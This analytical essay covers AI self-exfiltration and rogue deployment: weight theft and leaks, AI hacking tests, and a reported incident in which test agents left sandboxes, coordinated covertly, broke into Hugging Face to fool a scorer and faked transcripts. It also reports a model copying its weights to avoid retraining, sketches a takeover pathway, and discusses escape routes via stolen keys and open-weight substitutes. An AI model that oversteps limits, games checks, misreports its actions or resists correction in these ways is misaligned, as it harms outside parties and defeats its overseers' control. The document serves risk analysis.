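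Anthropic now treats its models as possible insiders. Its plan for logging development work includes using AI to look for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". If models count as insiders, SL2 on RAND's scale offers no assurance against a company's own model, because SL2 does not cover insiders.

SL3 is harder to judge. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in one group because defending against either costs about the same, and it included the measures needed against both. But a disgruntled employee or a crime syndicate usually has either inside access or world-class hacking skill, not both. A capable model working as a coding agent could have both, so SL3 may protect less against Alder than its definition suggests.

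### One theft and one upload

If somebody steals Alder's weights and publishes them, Alder becomes an open-weight model in practice. In the earlier invented example, its chance of success rises to match Birch's for every later attempt, including attempts by other AIs that want to run Alder's weights. Improving security afterwards doesn't help with that model because, as RAND puts it, there is no longer any value in securing specific copies of a public model.

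Leading models have leaked for good before. RAND's 2024 study lists one clear example and a second that is open to debate. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

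Because a single leak is enough, the risk grows with the number of companies and years. Suppose that at each of five companies, there is a 2% chance per year that somebody steals and publishes the company's best model. If these events are independent, the probability of at least one such leak within five years is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

Most thieves wouldn't want to publish the weights, though. A state or a competitor would lose its advantage by doing so. An employee who believes AI should be open might publish them, and so might a criminal whose buyers have stopped paying. The weights can also leak from the thief, who may guard them less well than the developer did.

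A leaked Alder would still be easier to remove from rented servers than Birch, because no customer could lawfully run it. The leak would also matter less as open-weight models caught up, which would take six to ten months if the lag were the same as the AI Security Institute measured for 2025.

### What changes when the hacker is an AI

RAND's experts were thinking mostly of human attackers. Results published on 1 December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest this assumption is dated. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute hadn't planted a way into this network, though it had done so in an easier one that no model had beaten before April. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew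 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its simulated networks before.

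Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in public use. The network was smaller than most company networks, and although it had automated defences, no security team was watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after an initial break-in, though without login details. On the other hand, the institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models had no internet access.

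The extra access makes the test too easy to represent an outside attack, but it may make it more realistic for self-exfiltration, since a coding agent starts inside its developer's network. The lack of a security team is a bigger problem for both comparisons, because the test can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed. The network also wasn't designed to protect model weights, and the test didn't require moving terabytes of data. In the earlier example, a thief who broke in within 15 hours would still need 20 days to get the file out under the cap.

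Other tests show that some targets are still too hard. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Even so, the results create a problem for RAND's scale. It combines money, skill, staff, existing access and infrastructure into a single ranking of attackers, which makes sense if these mostly rise together. But with an AI that hacks well for $168 a run, a small criminal group could have the hacking ability of a much larger organisation without its staff or money. The group would still lack the larger organisation's spies and its influence over suppliers.

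RAND defines SL3 as security that can probably stop a crime syndicate, and its list of SL3 measures is what experts thought this would take in 2024. A company that has had every measure in place since then may no longer meet the definition, because crime syndicates have better tools. The standards at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that aren't meant to stop states have the same problem, because they assume that only states can do the most dangerous hacking.

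Low cost also allows many attempts. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total $16,800. RAND's experts, by contrast, rated the chance that a single operation would succeed.

So far, real attacks have been less inventive than those in the tests. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, many using cheap open models, but that none exploited a new weakness. Good basic security still stops such attacks, and an AI company presumably has better security than the typical victim.

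Defenders can use AI too, and the leading developers have the strongest models before anyone else, so they can search their own networks for flaws first. But one of the agency's senior officials warned in a blog post that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (covered in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A likely reason is that a mistake by a defender's agent can take down the company's own systems, while one by an attacker's agent usually just wastes a few dollars.

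Barriers that better hacking doesn't directly weaken, such as an output limit built into hardware or a network with no outside connection, should hold up best. RAND places these at SL4 and SL5, the top two of its five security levels, and warned that some of the changes needed for the highest levels could take years. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a network that it expected to stay difficult for some time, but the models broke into it the first time they were tested.

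## Can an AI act outside control without taking its weights?

Agents can act outside their developer's control while their model keeps running on the developer's servers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI heard about the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement and took another four days to discover that its own agents had done it.

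### How a test became a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that normally block such work. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale, and a research model of similar size that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never planned to release. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the research model.

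All the sandboxes could reach one internal server, which agents used to download software packages. Agents also found ways to use this server to get onto the internet and leave each other notes.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices notes between agents and forbidden internet access |
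| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they let continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI finds the compromise and rebuilds the server |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
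| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, then says so publicly |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process users' data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together.

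The agents left a small program on Hugging Face's systems that carried out their commands and sent back the results. Neither investigation describes a model running there. The agents worked from OpenAI's test runs, which also made them easy to stop. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended the runs, so OpenAI may have stopped the coordinators without knowing about the attack.

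### Eleven days to an alert

OpenAI got the alert that led to the agents' discovery 11 days after they returned to the internet on 8 July, and almost eight weeks after they first accessed it in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.

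OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem three times before the attack. The company admits it should have responded faster to some of these early signs, and says the people handling the July server crash didn't understand what the message board meant. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

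The agents weren't especially good at hiding from people, and mostly didn't try. METR found that they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but very little about how to avoid human attention. The long delay is therefore better evidence of poor monitoring than of stealth.

Detection didn't stop the agents immediately either. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began ending the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these were credentials belonging to OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned ExploitGym task three minutes before the shutdown began.

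Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions a separate case that month, disclosed a day earlier, in which a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### The agents wanted to pass

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The research model had been trained to be persistent. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

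Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and thought Hugging Face might hold useful files. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model assigned these labels, and the researchers didn't have time to check them closely.

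The extra check didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to warn a human.

Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to escape or survive, which is somewhat reassuring about this model's goals. The results are less reassuring about control, because a mundane goal was enough to lead hundreds of agents to attack an outside company.

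### Did the agents reach the weights?

OpenAI has not answered this question in its published accounts. By 23 July, the company had shut down the research model's family and locked down the weights, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. OpenAI also said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model (Quartz, 2026).

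These steps don't imply that anyone had taken the weights, since a company would also want to stop its own staff from running such a model. But OpenAI's assurances about the damage cover customer data and the operation of its products, and don't mention weights. Its technical report doesn't say which systems the 956 secrets could open, or whether any gave access to stored weights.

The independent investigation doesn't answer the question either. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the period they covered to end on 13 July, six days before the agents took over the research cluster. The extent of the security compromise was also out of scope. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, which didn't include attempts to reach weights.

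Some critics argued in the weeks after the disclosure that OpenAI should have to prove that no copy had left. They pointed out that OpenAI had missed the break-in for days, so its failure to notice a theft was weak evidence that none had happened. Other industries where accidents can kill many people have to show that their systems are safe, and the critics wanted AI companies to meet the same standard after every escape. They also asked whether the logs could be trusted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked more broadly for "radical transparency", including the release of the hack's details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

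Others thought theft of the weights very unlikely, because the weights are normally kept on separate servers from the sandboxes. An agent in a sandbox would have to cross much of the company's own network to reach them, and they expected this to set off more alarms than an attack on someone else's network.

I think the second group is probably right that no copy of the weights got out. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, and their own weights wouldn't have helped. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, less than 0.05% of the size of a two-terabyte model. But the argument that the weights were safe on separate servers became weaker on 19 July, when agents got administrator access to a cluster and read hundreds of secrets. Separation protects the weights only if none of those secrets gives access to the servers that hold them.

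The critics' worry about logs also has some basis. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases it found were small experiments aimed at the scorer, but METR couldn't rule out more serious tampering after 13 July. Records of outgoing network traffic, kept on machines that the agents never reached, would be better evidence than the agents' transcripts. OpenAI could also state whether any of the stolen credentials gave access to weights.

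### Could agents keep a hidden deployment going?

In July, people had launched the agents and knew they were running, but didn't know what the agents were doing. In an internal rogue deployment, people wouldn't even know that the agents were running. METR assessed this risk in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly did for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to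 rise substantially within months.

The conclusion has some caveats about independence. Companies could withdraw without public notice and could redact or anonymise their private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. However, the companies couldn't veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

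The July incident fits METR's conclusion fairly well, although it isn't a direct test. Agents could organise on a large scale without permission, but they lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July and to OpenAI's systems soon after they were discovered. They had put little effort into surviving a human investigation, so their quick removal doesn't show how a deployment designed to last would do.

Their work did outlast individual agents. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with more computing budget left, which then directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Neither handover required copying weights, because OpenAI kept supplying new agents that could use the notes and keys.

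### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued in August 2026 that a hidden deployment inside an AI company could eventually lead to a takeover. Speaking only for herself, she judged that the July incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, starting from the kinds of cheating publicly known six months before. Those mostly involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. Her scenario goes roughly like this:

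1. Agents set up a covert deployment inside an AI company.
2. They compromise the systems meant to find and remove it.
3. The company keeps buying chips and training better models, which the agents draw into their group.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls how new AI is developed.
5. Governments and militaries come to depend on the same systems, so the group can seize power.

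The weights don't have to leave the company. Staying is even an advantage for the AI, because the company pays for the hardware and supplies more capable models, while an escaped copy would have to find its own chips and would soon be out of date.

Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by early 2027, but gave no date for the later steps. Some readers misread this as a forecast of a takeover in six months and objected that AI wouldn't have robot armies or new weapons by then.

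A better objection is that many things would have to go right for the AI in this scenario. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. These chances are invented, and control over the monitors would make all the later steps easier, but someone who thinks the first step is likely can still think a takeover is unlikely.

The third step seems especially uncertain to me, since new models would have to side with a group they had no part in starting. The July attack is some evidence that they might. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when it began, over 90% quickly joined in, and OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. But these agents were all taking the same test, though their individual tasks differed, and most ran on the same model. They also interfered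 with each other, ignored requests to pause and sometimes refused to help. An alliance lasting years and several generations of models would be much harder to keep together.

Critics also asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no outside connection. Isolating the machines would be a good precaution for hacking tests, but it wouldn't work for agents that write a company's software, because they need access to its systems.

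Better monitoring is a more general answer. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Cotra worries that agents could compromise the monitors too. The agents in July obtained credentials for a security-monitoring tool even though they apparently had no plan to hide for long.

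### Borrowing a model instead of stealing it

An AI could also leave its developer's network without its weights by running only its harness elsewhere. The harness is ordinary software that fits on a cheap rented server. It would send prompts to a hosted model, which a company runs and sells access to over the internet, and carry out the commands the model returned. If the public can buy access to Alder, an Alder agent could start such a harness, give it a copy of its own log and let it continue the same work.

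An AI that uses a model through a provider skips two of the six usual steps, obtaining the weights and setting up inference, and needs an ordinary server rather than a rack of scarce chips. It still has to pay for access or steal it. Providers identify customers by keys, which work like passwords and which people sometimes publish by accident. The July agents found their first Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and later took dozens of keys for other companies' services from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those keys gave access to AI models.

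The provider can cut off this kind of AI far more easily than an outside copy. Every prompt and reply passes through the provider's servers, where it can look for signs of misuse. It can cancel a key, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials on 13 July, agents found their access no longer worked, and some simply reported this to the others.

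But the provider has to know which customer to cut off. Suppose it has a 10% chance each day of finding and cancelling any given stolen key. A single key then has about a 4% chance of lasting 30 days. If the provider finds each key independently, an AI with ten keys has about a 35% chance that at least one still works after 30 days. That chance could be lower if the accounts send similar prompts, because finding one could help the provider find the others. An AI could keep going for longer by finding a new key about every ten days, which is how long a key lasts on average at this rate.

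Some of the safeguards wouldn't apply to a model running in a rogue harness. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before it starts). A rogue harness could leave both out, but it couldn't remove the checks that the provider runs on its own servers or undo the model's training.

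The research model from July wasn't on public sale, so an outside harness would have needed a secret route back into OpenAI's network to use it. That route would have stopped working on 25 July, when OpenAI ended all inference on the model. The harness could then have switched to another company's model and kept its notes. Whether this would still be the same AI is partly a matter of definition, but the July handovers show that a different model can continue earlier agents' work.

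### Weights matter most after discovery

An AI can act outside human control, or do serious damage, without its own copy of the weights. A copy on outside hardware gives it a chance to continue after the developer has noticed and wants to stop it.

| Route | Where the model runs | What the AI needs | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing a permitted run | Developer's servers | A way out of the sandbox | End the run |
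| Internal rogue deployment | Developer's servers | Unnoticed use of the company's chips or models | Find it and shut it down |
| Outside harness, hosted model | Provider's servers | A small server and a working key | Cancel the key or withdraw the model |
| Outside copy | Hardware the developer doesn't control | The weights, suitable chips and upkeep | Find the hardware and get its owner to act |

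The developer or provider can end the first three once it knows about them, so how long they last depends mostly on how long they go unnoticed. With a 10% chance of discovery each day, agents would have about a 31% chance of going unnoticed for 11 days, as they did in July. That is long enough to steal data or sabotage a project. Staying hidden for years is much less likely. Even with a 1% daily chance of discovery, an AI would have less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year.

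This calculation assumes that the developer doesn't get worse at noticing hidden deployments. In Cotra's scenario the developer does get worse, because the agents gradually take over the systems that are supposed to find them. A hidden deployment could then last for years on the developer's own hardware, and the AI would not need to take its weights.

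## What changes when anyone can download the weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an AI can get them without breaching anyone's security. The developer also can no longer switch the model off.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts a closed model handles every prompt and reply. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), this lets the company detect misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards when somebody finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options for every copy that other people run. If Hugging Face deleted Birch's download page, people who already had the file could keep using it and pass it on.

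Developers can't rely on safety training either. A model's weights store its tendency to refuse harmful requests along with its skills. Anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

Open-weight models often have weak safeguards to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in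 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never past those of Claude models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published that comparison, though the other two tests also suggest that open-weight models have weak safeguards.

A lack of refusals mainly helps people who want to misuse a model. This lack is weak evidence about what the model would do unasked, since a model that obeys every request may not be inclined to escape.

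A developer can limit the risk for a while by delaying publication of the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the autumn, anyone could download the model.

### Hardware, money and a reason

In the earlier invented example, Birch has its weights from the start and still fails about three times in four. It needs suitable chips, a way to pay for or steal them, and a way to avoid shutdown for months. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice is probably finding servers that have such chips and that a model can reach and break into.

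The hardware obstacle is getting smaller. *Open-weight models*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year or less.

Birch also needs a reason to start. Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, although measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3 Opus a motive by training it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it this way or simply write a reason into the prompt.

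### Who starts an open-weight rogue AI?

A person who deliberately launches an agent can supply the chips, the money and a reason to run it, none of which come with published weights. People already use open models in attacks. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

"Rogue" is a poor description of such an attack as long as the attackers can stop their agents, because the agents are doing what their operators want. It fits better if the operators lose control and the agents go beyond their instructions. The term is harder to apply when someone deliberately releases self-copying agents with no off switch. Nobody can stop these agents, but they are still carrying out a human's wishes, and METR's definition of a rogue deployment excludes them because a human knows about them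 and approved them. The distinction should matter to the police, because arresting an operator may end the attack if the operator can still stop the agents, but otherwise the copies will keep running.

A person can also lose control of an agent by accident. Suppose somebody asks Birch to earn money online and gives it a rented server and a payment card. The server is due to close before the agent finishes, so the agent sets up a second copy of itself elsewhere without telling its owner. When the owner shuts down the first server, the second copy keeps working. This is a rogue AI in the full sense, even though its goal came from its owner and did not include escaping human control.

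Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in an evaluation by the security company Irregular. Cheating on a test is much less serious than setting up a hidden server, but OpenAI's July incident also began with agents trying to pass a test. OpenAI has a professional security team, yet it still needed several days after Hugging Face's announcement to work out that its own agents were responsible. Most people who run an open-weight agent at home probably have no monitoring.

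Publishing the weights also increases the number of operators who can make a mistake. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people run such agents, and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance per year of losing control of one. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is about 63%, even though the accident is very rare for any one operator. Most of the lost agents would probably fail quickly, because they would still have to keep themselves running.

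An agent could also download a copy on its own initiative. In their replication experiments, Air and colleagues told agents to copy the model, and some fetched the weights from Hugging Face without being told to get them there. Those agents chose only the source. Agents also download models for ordinary reasons, such as sorting a folder of photographs. A download becomes part of a rogue deployment only if the agent runs the model without permission and hides it or otherwise prevents people from stopping it.

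Someone deliberately launching a model and then losing control of it seems the most likely of these routes for now. It requires the least skill from the model at the start, and the model doesn't have to develop a motive of its own.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

By the best current estimates, the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the closed models, depending on the test. Publishing weights would matter much less if the gap were years.

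*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale of general ability. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

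The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Measured this way, the gap grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking when it combined scores from several cybersecurity tests into one index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. GLM-5.3 was therefore about six to seven months behind. Some models' scores come from only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

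AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 represented the best closed models of June 2026, and Kimi's weights came out in November, so Kimi was about five months behind the best closed models.

For a rogue AI, the ability to work alone for a long time matters more than general test scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

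| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |

Open-weight models may do worse on long tasks than their general scores suggest. In July, AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though it considered the long-attack result weaker evidence. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

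The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public questions. All these figures leave out closed models that companies haven't released, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

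Forecasts that the lag will soon disappear deserve some suspicion. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on a popular index of general ability and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had doubted the forecast himself, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months.

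### What a few months' lead is worth

According to Fasano and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came out in August with strong abilities of the same kind. It still scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so an open-weight model can gain a dangerous skill before it fully matches the closed model that first had it.

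Two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network by 1 December. By the same arithmetic, with a lag of three to seven months, an open-weight model would be able to do so between roughly March and July 2027. In AISI's December comparison, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed that network.

So good security at Alder's developer protects Alder's weights for as long as it works, but it keeps Alder's abilities out of other hands for only a few months. In the earlier invented example, each of five companies had a 2% chance per year that somebody would steal and publish its best model. Over seven months, the chance of at least one such leak is

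1 − 0.98^(5 × 7/12) ≈ 6%

On these numbers, the public is much more likely to first get a model of Alder's ability through ordinary publication than through theft. But theft would matter more for the newest models, because no open-weight equivalent would exist yet.

The delay gives defenders time to use the better closed models to fix their software. Those models keep improving, so a rogue open-weight AI might face defenders whose tools are several months ahead of it. But this only helps on machines whose owners use the tools, and moving a large company's systems to safer software can take longer than seven months.

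The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped, the lag would grow until another developer replaced them. Governments could force companies to stop, but Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and declined to impose one.

### Could a closed agent run an open-weight model instead?

If Alder can't take its own weights, it could download Birch's and run those on an outside server. Air and colleagues mention this kind of substitution as a way for a rogue AI to avoid the difficulty of running a frontier model.

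Alder would avoid its developer's security entirely. It could choose a model that fits the hardware it can get and run it with public software. The copy would also look like any other customer's. But Alder would have to accept a weaker model, probably three to seven months behind, or further behind if it needed one small enough for a single chip.

In the earlier table, Alder's chance of getting its own weights, starting a copy and keeping it running for a year was 0.0024. Suppose that a substitute is only half as good at staying alive, with a chance of 0.15 instead of 0.3. It then succeeds with probability

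1 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12

That is fifty times Alder's chance with its own weights. If Alder's goal survives the change of model only half the time, the overall chance that the goal persists falls to 0.06, which is still twenty-five times the chance with Alder's own weights.

Whether the goal would survive depends on where it is stored. Alder can pass a goal written in the prompt or the log to any model, because it is text. In the longest replication run by Air and colleagues, each copy passed the original prompt to the next. The July agents at OpenAI also left keys and code that agents running on a different model later used. The written instruction "find the solutions to this test" would probably work about as well for Birch as for Alder.

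A goal trained into Alder's weights is harder to pass on. Alder may not be able to describe it accurately, and Birch may not accept it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to start in 62% of the first-stage runs, often because it treated the task as unauthorised access, although rewording the task could get around this. Alder could fine-tune Birch to remove its refusals, or try distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs. Distillation might transfer more of Alder's behaviour than a note would, but it takes chips and time, and Alder would have trouble checking that the new model still followed the goal months later, just as AI companies have trouble checking Alder.

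If Alder wants to preserve itself, substitution doesn't help much, because its weights stay behind and only its notes survive. An AI that mainly wants to finish a task has less reason to care which model does the work. The agents in July seemed to care mainly about finishing their tasks, which makes substitution more plausible.

A stronger model could also help a weaker one get started. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of Qwen in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 19% for Qwen itself, but researchers had told it to do so. Once the stronger model has set up a copy of the weaker one, that copy has to survive with the weaker model's skills.

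An outside harness could use Alder through a stolen key for difficult work and keep Birch, an open-weight model, in reserve. If the provider cancelled the key, the agent would become less capable, but it could continue on Birch with the same notes and goal. Cutting off a hosted model is therefore less effective when a good open-weight model is available.

### The case for publishing anyway

Open-weight models have large benefits. AISI points out that organisations can run them without sending private data to another company, adapt them to their own tasks, and rely on them because no provider can change or withdraw them. Open-weight models also make some safety research possible, including part of AISI's own. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who use a small model on a phone to diagnose cassava disease in places with no signal.

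Some of these benefits come from the same properties that make a rogue copy hard to stop. A model that keeps working when its developer disappears or the internet connection fails is useful to a farmer, but those properties would also help a rogue AI avoid being shut down.

Hugging Face had a more urgent reason to use an open-weight model in July. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, running it on the company's own machines.

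The attacking agents had no such restrictions. Willison argues that limits on hosted models may make people less safe if they stop defenders and leave attackers free to use something else.

This is a strong argument for giving defenders a capable model that will answer them, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone, because a provider could approve security teams in advance. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, and its chosen partners found more than 10,000 software flaws before similar models became widely available. But someone has to choose the partners, and an organisation that has just discovered a break-in can't wait weeks for approval. Also, once GLM-5.2 was public, blocking Hugging Face's requests to closed models did little to stop attackers from getting help.

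Critics of publication reply that attackers gain more than defenders from the same model. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before the updates reach users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from those fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

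Mozilla could use the same model to find such flaws earlier, and could shorten the delay before updates arrive. But it has to get every fix to about 200 million users, while an attacker needs only one flaw and some users who haven't updated. The experiment is good evidence that attackers have an advantage during that delay, though it doesn't measure how many flaws defenders would find with the model in the meantime.

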